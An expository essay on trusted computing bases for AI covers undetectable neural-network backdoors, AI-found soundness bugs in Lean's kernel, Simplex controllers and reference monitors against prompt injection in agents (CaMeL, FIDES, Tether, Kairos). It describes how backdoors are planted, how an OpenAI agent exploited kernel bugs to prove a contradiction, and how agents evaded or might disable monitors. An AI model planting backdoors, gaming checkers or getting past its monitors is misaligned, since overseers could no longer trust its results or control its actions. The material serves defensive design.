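Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified the part of a GPT-2-sized model that decides which kind of quotation mark should close a quotation. Somani first modified the model, for example by replacing some components with short programs. The proof covers 1,280 prompts, few enough to test one by one, but it also shows that small changes inside the model do not change the answer. It does not cover other prompts or tasks.

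### Backdoors that no audit can find

Anyone who read the right code could have found the trap door in Multics. A trap door in a neural network, usually called a backdoor, can be much harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect.

Their first construction works with any network and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. In an image, for example, the signature could be hidden in faint variations of the pixels. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see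 any difference, but an auditor who examines the network's parameters might notice the added component.

The second construction also defeats inspection, but only for certain training methods that set part of the network to random numbers and never change them. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. An auditor with the parameters and the training data still cannot distinguish the result from a network that uses truly random numbers. The attacker can even follow the agreed training method on the agreed data, as long as they control the random numbers.

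Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, as most cryptography does. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the second result for the methods companies use to train large language models, so it does not show that such models have undetectable backdoors, or that attackers can plant them. But it does limit verification. A fast verifier that approved every honest network and rejected every backdoored one would be a backdoor detector. If the assumptions hold, no such detector can exist for the networks in the second result, so any fast verifier must either approve some backdoored networks or refuse to certify some honest ones.

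In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer for *x* + *r* is always the answer for *x* plus the answer for *r*. The user picks a random *r*, runs the network on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The network never receives *x* itself, so a trigger hidden in *x* has no effect. The method needs a task with a suitable mathematical structure, which judging whether an email is fraudulent does not appear to have.

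An owner who trains the network and generates the random numbers also prevents the second attack. Controlling the training process may therefore give more assurance than inspecting the finished network, though poisoned training data would still be a risk.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Interpretability researchers long thought that individual neurons were a poor starting point for analysing a network. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons mix unrelated concepts, an auditor cannot read a network neuron by neuron as they would a program line by line. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

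Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of these outputs have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

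*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A good explanation should therefore predict something. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested this by having AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions also helped to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A made-up explanation would be unlikely to pass these tests.

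In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of modified models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the modified models. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which an auditor who only questioned the model might miss. If these findings hold up, they would make audits more useful. But comparing neurons requires an original that the auditor trusts, and the researchers who hid the behaviours did not use cryptography to conceal them.

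Readable neurons would still not give the assurance of a verified kernel. Programmers can read every line of Linux, yet it has thousands of faults, because the faults come from how the lines work together. Even if Cammarata is right about all the neurons, a network would be like Linux, readable but not verified as seL4 is, and it would be far larger. In a model with a million neurons, the 2 to 4 percent that nobody understands would amount to 40,000 to 80,000 positive or negative outputs, and a planted backdoor might need only a few of them.

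The science is also weakest on the interactions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that most methods explain how a model produces a single token. It is still hard to explain behaviour that develops over many tokens, or to tell whether an explanation covers every mechanism involved. An auditor who finds one harmless reason for a behaviour therefore can't rule out a second, harmful one.

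### Could a smaller network do the job?

When a component is too large to analyse, engineers traditionally make it smaller. They can do this to a neural network by pruning it, which means removing parts that contribute little. Tigges and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B seems to use few of its neurons at a time. For each token, the model selects groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error increased by only 2.9 percent.

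Each token needs a different set of neurons, so the full model has to keep them all and does not become 92 percent smaller. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent limit and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. An audit of the neurons behind a single token in the largest model would therefore cover nearly a thousand times as many neurons as a whole ACAS Xu network has.

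A rise of only 2.9 percent in average error on ordinary text can also hide a large change in rare cases. Pruning might remove a backdoor that almost never activates or a safeguard that is just as rarely needed, and the average would hardly change in either case.

Another option is distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, then use only the small one. But the large network stays in the TCB, because the small one may have copied its mistakes. Verifying the small network could remove that dependence, but that again requires a specification and a network small enough to verify. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition suggest that networks of that size lose much of their ability, at least on images.

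Researchers have also tried to replace networks with ordinary programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes two methods. The first restricts a transformer during training so that developers can convert the result into a program. The second recovers readable programs from transformers after training, and has worked on small transformers trained on simple algorithms and artificial languages. A person could have written many of those programs directly, without training a network.

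Small networks are most promising for narrow tasks with measurable inputs. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. Engineers can state rules for it in terms of distances, angles and speeds, and tools can check those rules for every input in a given range. A language model that reads a stranger's email does not receive such measurements, and its owner cannot say in advance which possible emails are attacks.

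## When can a small checker replace trust in a neural network?

Even if nobody can verify a neural network, its owner may still be able to check its outputs. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is right. The check works no matter who found the factors or how, so whoever found them is outside the TCB.

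The same arrangement works for harder problems. An untrusted producer of any size proposes results, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects each one. Lampson and colleagues used it in 1992 to decide who may access a file, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich used it for the xv6 proofs.

### Theorems that only a kernel can create

Proof checking is the clearest case. In the 1970s the computer scientist Robin Milner developed LCF, a program for constructing mathematical proofs, and designed the programming language ML for it. ML let Milner separate a small proof kernel from the rest of the program using an *abstract type*, a kind of data that only a few chosen functions can create (Paulson, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026).

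In LCF, "theorem" is such a type. One kernel function takes the theorem "A" and the theorem "if A then B", and returns the theorem "B". A few others apply the remaining rules of logic. Users can write enormous programs to search for proofs, but these programs can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. A mistake in a search program may therefore stop it from finding a proof, but cannot make it produce a false theorem. HOL Light, a later system of this kind, has a kernel of roughly 400 lines.

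Lean, a proof language used by mathematicians, isolates its kernel differently. According to Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, Lean's search programs write out the complete proof as data, then a separate checker examines it. Anyone can check the same proof with a different program, but the stored proofs can be huge.

Lean's kernel is also much larger than HOL Light's. In the forum thread *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked how many lines of code a user has to trust. The mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for Lean's own kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for the outside checkers, including some code that the checkers don't strictly need.

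Paulson thinks Lean has too much in its kernel. In HOL Light and Isabelle, developers build features such as recursive data structures outside the kernel from a few basic rules. This takes a lot of work, but it means a mistake in those features cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean's developers put several such features into the kernel.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make a checker untrustworthy, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Carneiro (2024) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4 added features to the kernel for speed, including arithmetic on large numbers and nested data types, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

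The best-known one appeared in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main outside checker, accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof needed a different bug in each:

- Lean's kernel translates nested data types into simpler ones. Some parts of a definition could disappear in the translation, so the kernel never checked them.
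- nanoda did check those parts, but Kumar had used a week-old version that failed to check a name elsewhere. The part that Lean's kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. A second checker therefore adds little protection against mistakes it shares with the first.

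Paulson wrote at the time that he knew of no case where an outside checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker helps in everyday use.

The Collatz exploit had to send a definition straight to the kernel because Lean's front end would have rejected it. Some users suggested restricting this route. De Moura refused, arguing that the front end is untrusted by design and that an attacker could still bypass it by writing the compiled files directly.

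Other bugs followed. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that AI testing had found. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a flaw outside the kernel's logic, in a function that extracts substrings. The flaw made Lean show a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

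A producer that tries millions of candidates until the checker accepts one may find bugs in the checker without anyone intending it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

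### Checkers with their own proofs

In response to these bugs, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche and a proof of its correctness. The proof shows that con-leche accepts only definitions and theorems that make sense in ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche needs about 30 percent fewer instructions than Lean's own kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

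A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche run incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to contain the same bug.

This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. Other checkers can reduce this risk by checking the proof too.

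### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers faced a hard test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, roughly 850 times van Doorn's estimate for the kernel.

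*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof correct on 21 November, though nobody could have read it all in a day. The table lists the main checkers that accepted it.

| Checker | Written in | Does the checker have its own proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | no |
| nanoda | Rust | no |
| lean4lean | Lean | not yet published in full |
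| con-leche | Lean | yes |
| con-ron | Rust | yes |

Checking a very large proof took minutes. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file. nanoda checked it in 28 minutes with 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support, but a newer build of con-leche accepted it.

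On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter, rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through six kernels, including a hardened version of Lean's own, and all accepted it. The rewrite has the same statement and axioms as the original, so a reader has to trust the same things. It mainly helps people who want to understand the argument.

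Checking the proof let mathematicians be sure that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. Rubinstein's explanation of the proof, a 265-page draft he wrote with several AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the draft doesn't prove.

### What still has to be trusted

As with xv6, people have to check for themselves that the theorem means what they intended. Mathlib's one-line version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented this statement and the theory behind it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

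Statements are not always so easy to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

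Some statements also need thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. The proof is evidence because a random mistake would probably make such a precise statement false, but a mistake could also make the statement easier to prove.

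Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a dishonest author could assume the result instead of proving it. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list for the Riemann hypothesis contained only Lean's three standard ones.

Those axioms and Lean's rules must also be free of contradictions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) notes that earlier work showed Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction there, but nobody can rule one out without making similar assumptions.

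If Lean is consistent, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain test. If the hypothesis were false, some number would fail, and Lean could prove this by calculating the result. Lean would then contain proofs of both the hypothesis and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that the claim that a program is safe can have the same form.

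**The kernel.** At least one of the checkers needs to be correct, because a false proof would have had to get past all of them, including two that come with proofs of their own. Claude helped to write both con-leche and the Riemann proof, but a different author wrote nanoda, which does not depend on con-leche's proof.

The hardware, operating system and compilers have to work correctly while the checker runs. Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same exported file, so a fault in one computer could not have produced the result. Compiling a Lean library can run code that its author wrote, so the proof must also be kept from tampering with the machine. The Lean Language Reference recommends compiling untrusted proofs in a sandbox and checking the exported file outside it, and lists the sandbox among what users still have to trust.

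Claude isn't on this list. Nobody has to know how it found the proof or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The commands a controller sends to a machine do not come with proofs, and the same command can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a way to use an unverified controller safely.

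Simplex uses two controllers. The complex one performs better and normally runs the machine, while the other is simple enough to verify. A small decision program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can bring the machine into a state from which the simple one could not recover it. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a backup based on the older control rules of the Boeing 747.

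Engineers must first find the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. The decision program then lets the complex controller act for another moment only if the machine is certain to still be in this region afterwards. One way to find the region is to look for an energy-like quantity that never increases while the simple controller is in charge. If all states with this quantity below some limit are safe, a machine that starts below the limit will stay safe under that controller.

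For example, suppose a car is approaching a wall at speed *v*, the complex controller can accelerate it by at most *a*, and the decision program checks it every *T* seconds. The simple controller only brakes, with deceleration *b*. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates fully until the next check, so the car covers *vT* + ½*aT*² before braking starts and needs another (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b* to stop. The decision program has to switch to the simple controller while the distance to the wall is still at least the sum of the two.

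At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 3, *T* = 0.1 and *b* = 6, the sum is 36.4 metres. The calculation is the same even if the complex controller is a neural network with a trillion parameters.

It depends on a correct model of the car and the road. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs 70.7 metres to stop. A decision program that still assumes 6 m/s² switches at 36.4 metres, and in the worst case the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. The assumption about the brakes is therefore part of the TCB, even if every line of the program is correct.

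The method also needs a safe state that the simple controller can reach. Stopping can be a safe state for a car, but not for an aircraft in flight. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used a system in F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls up. The pilot serves as the complex controller. The system works because it has a map of the terrain and because climbing away is nearly always safe.

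Several groups have used Simplex with neural networks. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), by Phan and colleagues, a network controls the system until its next command would be unsafe, and a verified controller then takes over. The network trains on the cases in which it failed and regains control once the system is safely inside the recovery region.

The decision program also has to know the machine's current state, such as the distance to the wall in the example. A radar sensor can measure that distance directly, but if a second neural network estimates it from camera images, a wrong estimate can cause a crash, so that network is in the TCB. Simplex can remove a decision-making network from the TCB, but not a network that is the decision program's only source of information.

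### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to very capable, general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

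The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, the verifier might prove that a plan for running an electricity grid has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout. The car is a small example of the same scheme, with its equations of motion as the world model and "do not hit the wall" as the specification.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme set out to build languages for writing world models and specifications, use AI to produce plans with proofs, and test the approach in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. By 2026 it had mainly supported theory, software tools and early work on applications. It does not appear to have produced a general-purpose AI system that operates under such a guarantee.

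Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification cannot give strong guarantees about the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it holds in the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. Engineers have good models of brakes, but nobody has a model that reliably predicts what a new molecule will do in the human body, or how millions of people will respond to a message. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions precisely enough, or that AI will soon remove these obstacles.

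The world model becomes a large trusted component that nobody has verified. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Even if a proof shows that the chance of harm is below one in a million *if the model is right*, the upper bound on the total chance of harm is still just over 1 percent, and a better proof would barely lower it. A capable AI could make this worse. If it searches for plans the verifier accepts, it may find some that pass only because of an error in the model, much as a search for proofs can find a bug in the checker.

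Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. Bridge engineers design for a load heavier than any they expect, rather than predicting the path of every lorry. Similarly, a world model can allow for a range of possible outcomes, and the proof can cover the worst of them. People can also inspect a written model, which they can't do with whatever a neural network has learned about the world. And if sensors show that the world no longer matches the model, the system can switch to a simple backup, as in Simplex.

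These replies are convincing for power grids, factories and other systems that engineers already model. They are weaker for an AI that deals with people, because worst-case assumptions would rule out almost everything it might do. If an assistant's model allows that any message could lead someone to do something terrible, no message will pass the check. Switching to a backup helps only when the harm develops slowly enough to notice and the system can still reach a safe state.

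### Three conditions

A small checker can replace trust in a neural network only if somebody can write down what counts as a correct result. This specification was one line of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, given Mathlib's definitions, and one inequality for the car. It was 1,591 lines for the simple xv6 commands, and nobody has a specification for a good answer to a customer's complaint.

Checking an answer also has to be much easier than producing it, or the checker will be as slow and complicated as the producer. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. A kernel needs none of the insight that went into such a proof, because it only has to confirm that each step follows a rule. Many useful answers are harder to check.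 Checking a medical diagnosis, for example, may take as much knowledge as making it.

Finally, every result has to pass the checker before anyone relies on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. According to Xena, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. In about 38 of the papers with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem, so a kernel could accept all of the code without checking that theorem.

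## Can a small monitor secure an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling software tools, which may read email, edit files or send payments. A small checker could vet each of these actions before it runs, as Lean's kernel checks proofs. Agents need such a checker because the model reads the user's request, web pages, emails and files as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. A stranger may therefore be able to give the agent orders by emailing the user, an attack called prompt injection.

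Many designers now leave an agent's model outside the TCB and put a reference monitor between the model and its tools. Anderson's panel treated users' programs the same way in 1972. If an attacker tricks the model into proposing a harmful action, the monitor can refuse to carry it out. The defence no longer depends on the model's ability to recognise attacks, which is unreliable.

### Writing the plan before reading the mail

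In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but all untrusted text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "display summary 1", without receiving their contents.

This left a gap, because the quarantined model might still return a false value, such as the wrong address for a document. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes the gap with a small interpreter that records where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

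1. The privileged model, which has seen only the request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and marks it as untrusted, since anyone could have written it.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
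4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the security policy. The program may always read mail, but may send it only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings don't already list the address as trusted, the interpreter asks the user.

Whoever wrote the email may be able to make the quarantined model get the address wrong, but they cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before either model read the email. The privileged model can still misinterpret the request, but a stranger cannot influence how it does so.

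Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 629 test cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, later tested CaMeL on the same benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and with nobody available to approve actions. CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 0.2 percent, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 82.7 to 38.0 percent. Hempel and colleagues were promoting a rival system and ran each test only once. CaMeL would also have completed more tasks if a user had answered its questions.

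CaMeL is least suited to tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent discovers along the way. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites the original evaluation of AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, in which CaMeL completed none of them.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose its next step after each result, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. Combined data gets the stricter of each label. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The monitor can then enforce two simple rules:

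- An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- An agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The labels alone would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act. Once the model reads one untrusted email, the whole conversation and everything the model proposes afterwards become untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in named variables, as Willison suggested, and a quarantined model can answer questions about them in a restricted form. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model reports only "yes" or "no" to the main model, which is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and names into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading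 it. A stranger could still cause a false calendar entry, but could not make the agent send a file.

On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent without policies carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. With policies on, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was real. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

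| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of these losses occurred because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. Other losses were deliberate, because the policy is designed to stop the agent from following instructions in untrusted files, and many banking tasks tell it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. In banking and messaging, more than 40 percent of tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5 percent in office work.

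FIDES tracks the data an agent sends, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the confidential data that led to those calls. This is a covert channel like the one in Rushby's office.

### What the monitors of 2026 trust

Several newer systems apply similar rules but place the monitor differently. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks a message to an outsider if both untrusted input has influenced the message and the agent has used sensitive data. The agent can therefore email an outsider a summary of a supplier's document, but not if it has also opened a confidential file. The rules are written in Datalog, a database query language whose evaluation always ends with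 a definite answer.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do after the monitor refuses an action. The agent can read an untrusted web page in a temporary branch of its conversation and bring back only a completed form, with fields such as a ticket number and a severity level. It can also ask an approver to allow one exact action, and the approval covers only that action. No attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 test runs, and APPA completed between 64 and 91 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The runs reused 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would be.

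Both systems check calls to tools that the monitor knows about. Hempel and colleagues point out that a script the agent writes and runs can take actions that don't appear in those calls. The monitor then fails Anderson's requirement to check every access, unless the operator prevents the agent from running scripts.

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos, which puts the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. Some actions look harmless at first. For example, an installation guide may ask the agent to add a script to a project, and only running the script will show whether it is hostile. Kairos can hold such a change in a temporary copy, let the agent continue, and decide whether to allow the change before it becomes permanent.

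Tether, a monitor from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's system calls. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the inventory's confidentiality label moved with its data into the file.

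Tether's policy engine is written in Lean, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy. One is that data marked "secret" never enters the agent's working memory, however many steps the agent takes. The proofs start from descriptions such as "copy file A to file B" and don't show that Tether derives these descriptions correctly from system calls. The team tested that step with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

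AgentKernel, a broader design from the DeepKernel Lab, also covers agents' identities and long-term memory. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) include two language-model classifiers in its TCB, one to filter what reaches the agent and one to help decide which actions to permit. They acknowledge that the TCB is large and that they have not minimised it, and they left formal proofs and full measurements for later work.

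| System | What its designers count as trusted | Where a language model may decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE | the code that intercepts actions, the record of influences, the rule checker | in a rule that calls a classifier |
| APPA | the monitor, descriptions of tools, approvers, programs that clean or label data | as an approver |
| Kairos | the isolation layer, the monitor, the host computer | when the policy cannot settle a case |
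| Tether | the host's kernel, the system-call tracer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the code that interprets system calls, Lean | nowhere |
| AgentKernel | an identity registry, the agent kernel, three adapters, enforcement code in the operating system, cryptography, two classifiers | in both classifiers |

These lists depend on the guarantee each team wants to make. Hempel and colleagues leave their deciding model out of the TCB because it cannot let an action bypass the monitor. But a wrong decision by that model can allow an unauthorised action, so the model belongs in the TCB if the policy is to prevent all such actions.

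### The operating system underneath

Hempel and colleagues repeat Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but assume rather than demonstrate that Kairos is small enough to validate. The host computer in their TCB also runs Linux, which is far too large to verify. Tether has a verified policy engine, but it depends on the same kind of kernel, so its proofs offer no protection if that kernel fails.

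The two systems expose this kernel to different degrees. In Kairos, the agent has its own kernel inside the virtual machine and can reach the host only through a few channels for files, network traffic and the terminal. Under Tether, the agent's commands make system calls to the same kernel the monitor relies on. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on that kernel from their claims, as most work on sandboxes does.

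That exclusion is harder to accept for an AI agent than for an ordinary program, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find and combine flaws in Linux. If an attacker influenced an agent with similar skill, the agent might be able to disable its monitor. A designer could reduce this risk by running the monitor on a separate computer or by isolating the agent with a verified kernel such as seL4.

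### Who writes the policy?

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it is given. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy matches what the user wants, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that page and write in the comment box, but do nothing else with the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could erase the conversation and derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered. If the system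 keeps the conversation, untrusted text from the page may influence the new policy.

Designers also have trouble finding the right place to apply a policy. Many agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks at certain positions on the screen would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. A message that posts a comment has a clear meaning, however the agent produced it. This works best when the website's developers describe what each message does.

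A policy cannot simply forbid the agent to follow instructions it finds during a task, because users often want it to follow them. An agent asked to summarise issue 745 may read that the problem depends on another issue and reasonably summarise both. Tool documentation also comes from outside, and the agent must act on it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such instructions to code that a web page loads from other sites. A browser can restrict each script according to the site it came from, but an agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

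The same monitor can give very different results under different policies. FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo under the policies of Costa and colleagues. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote their own policies for FIDES and tested it on their own simulated company workflows, where 26 to 35 percent of attacks succeeded. Their policies did not express some of the restrictions the workflows needed, such as the exact recipient of a document. The result is weak evidence of how FIDES would perform under the best possible policy, but it shows how much the monitor's performance depends on who writes the policy.

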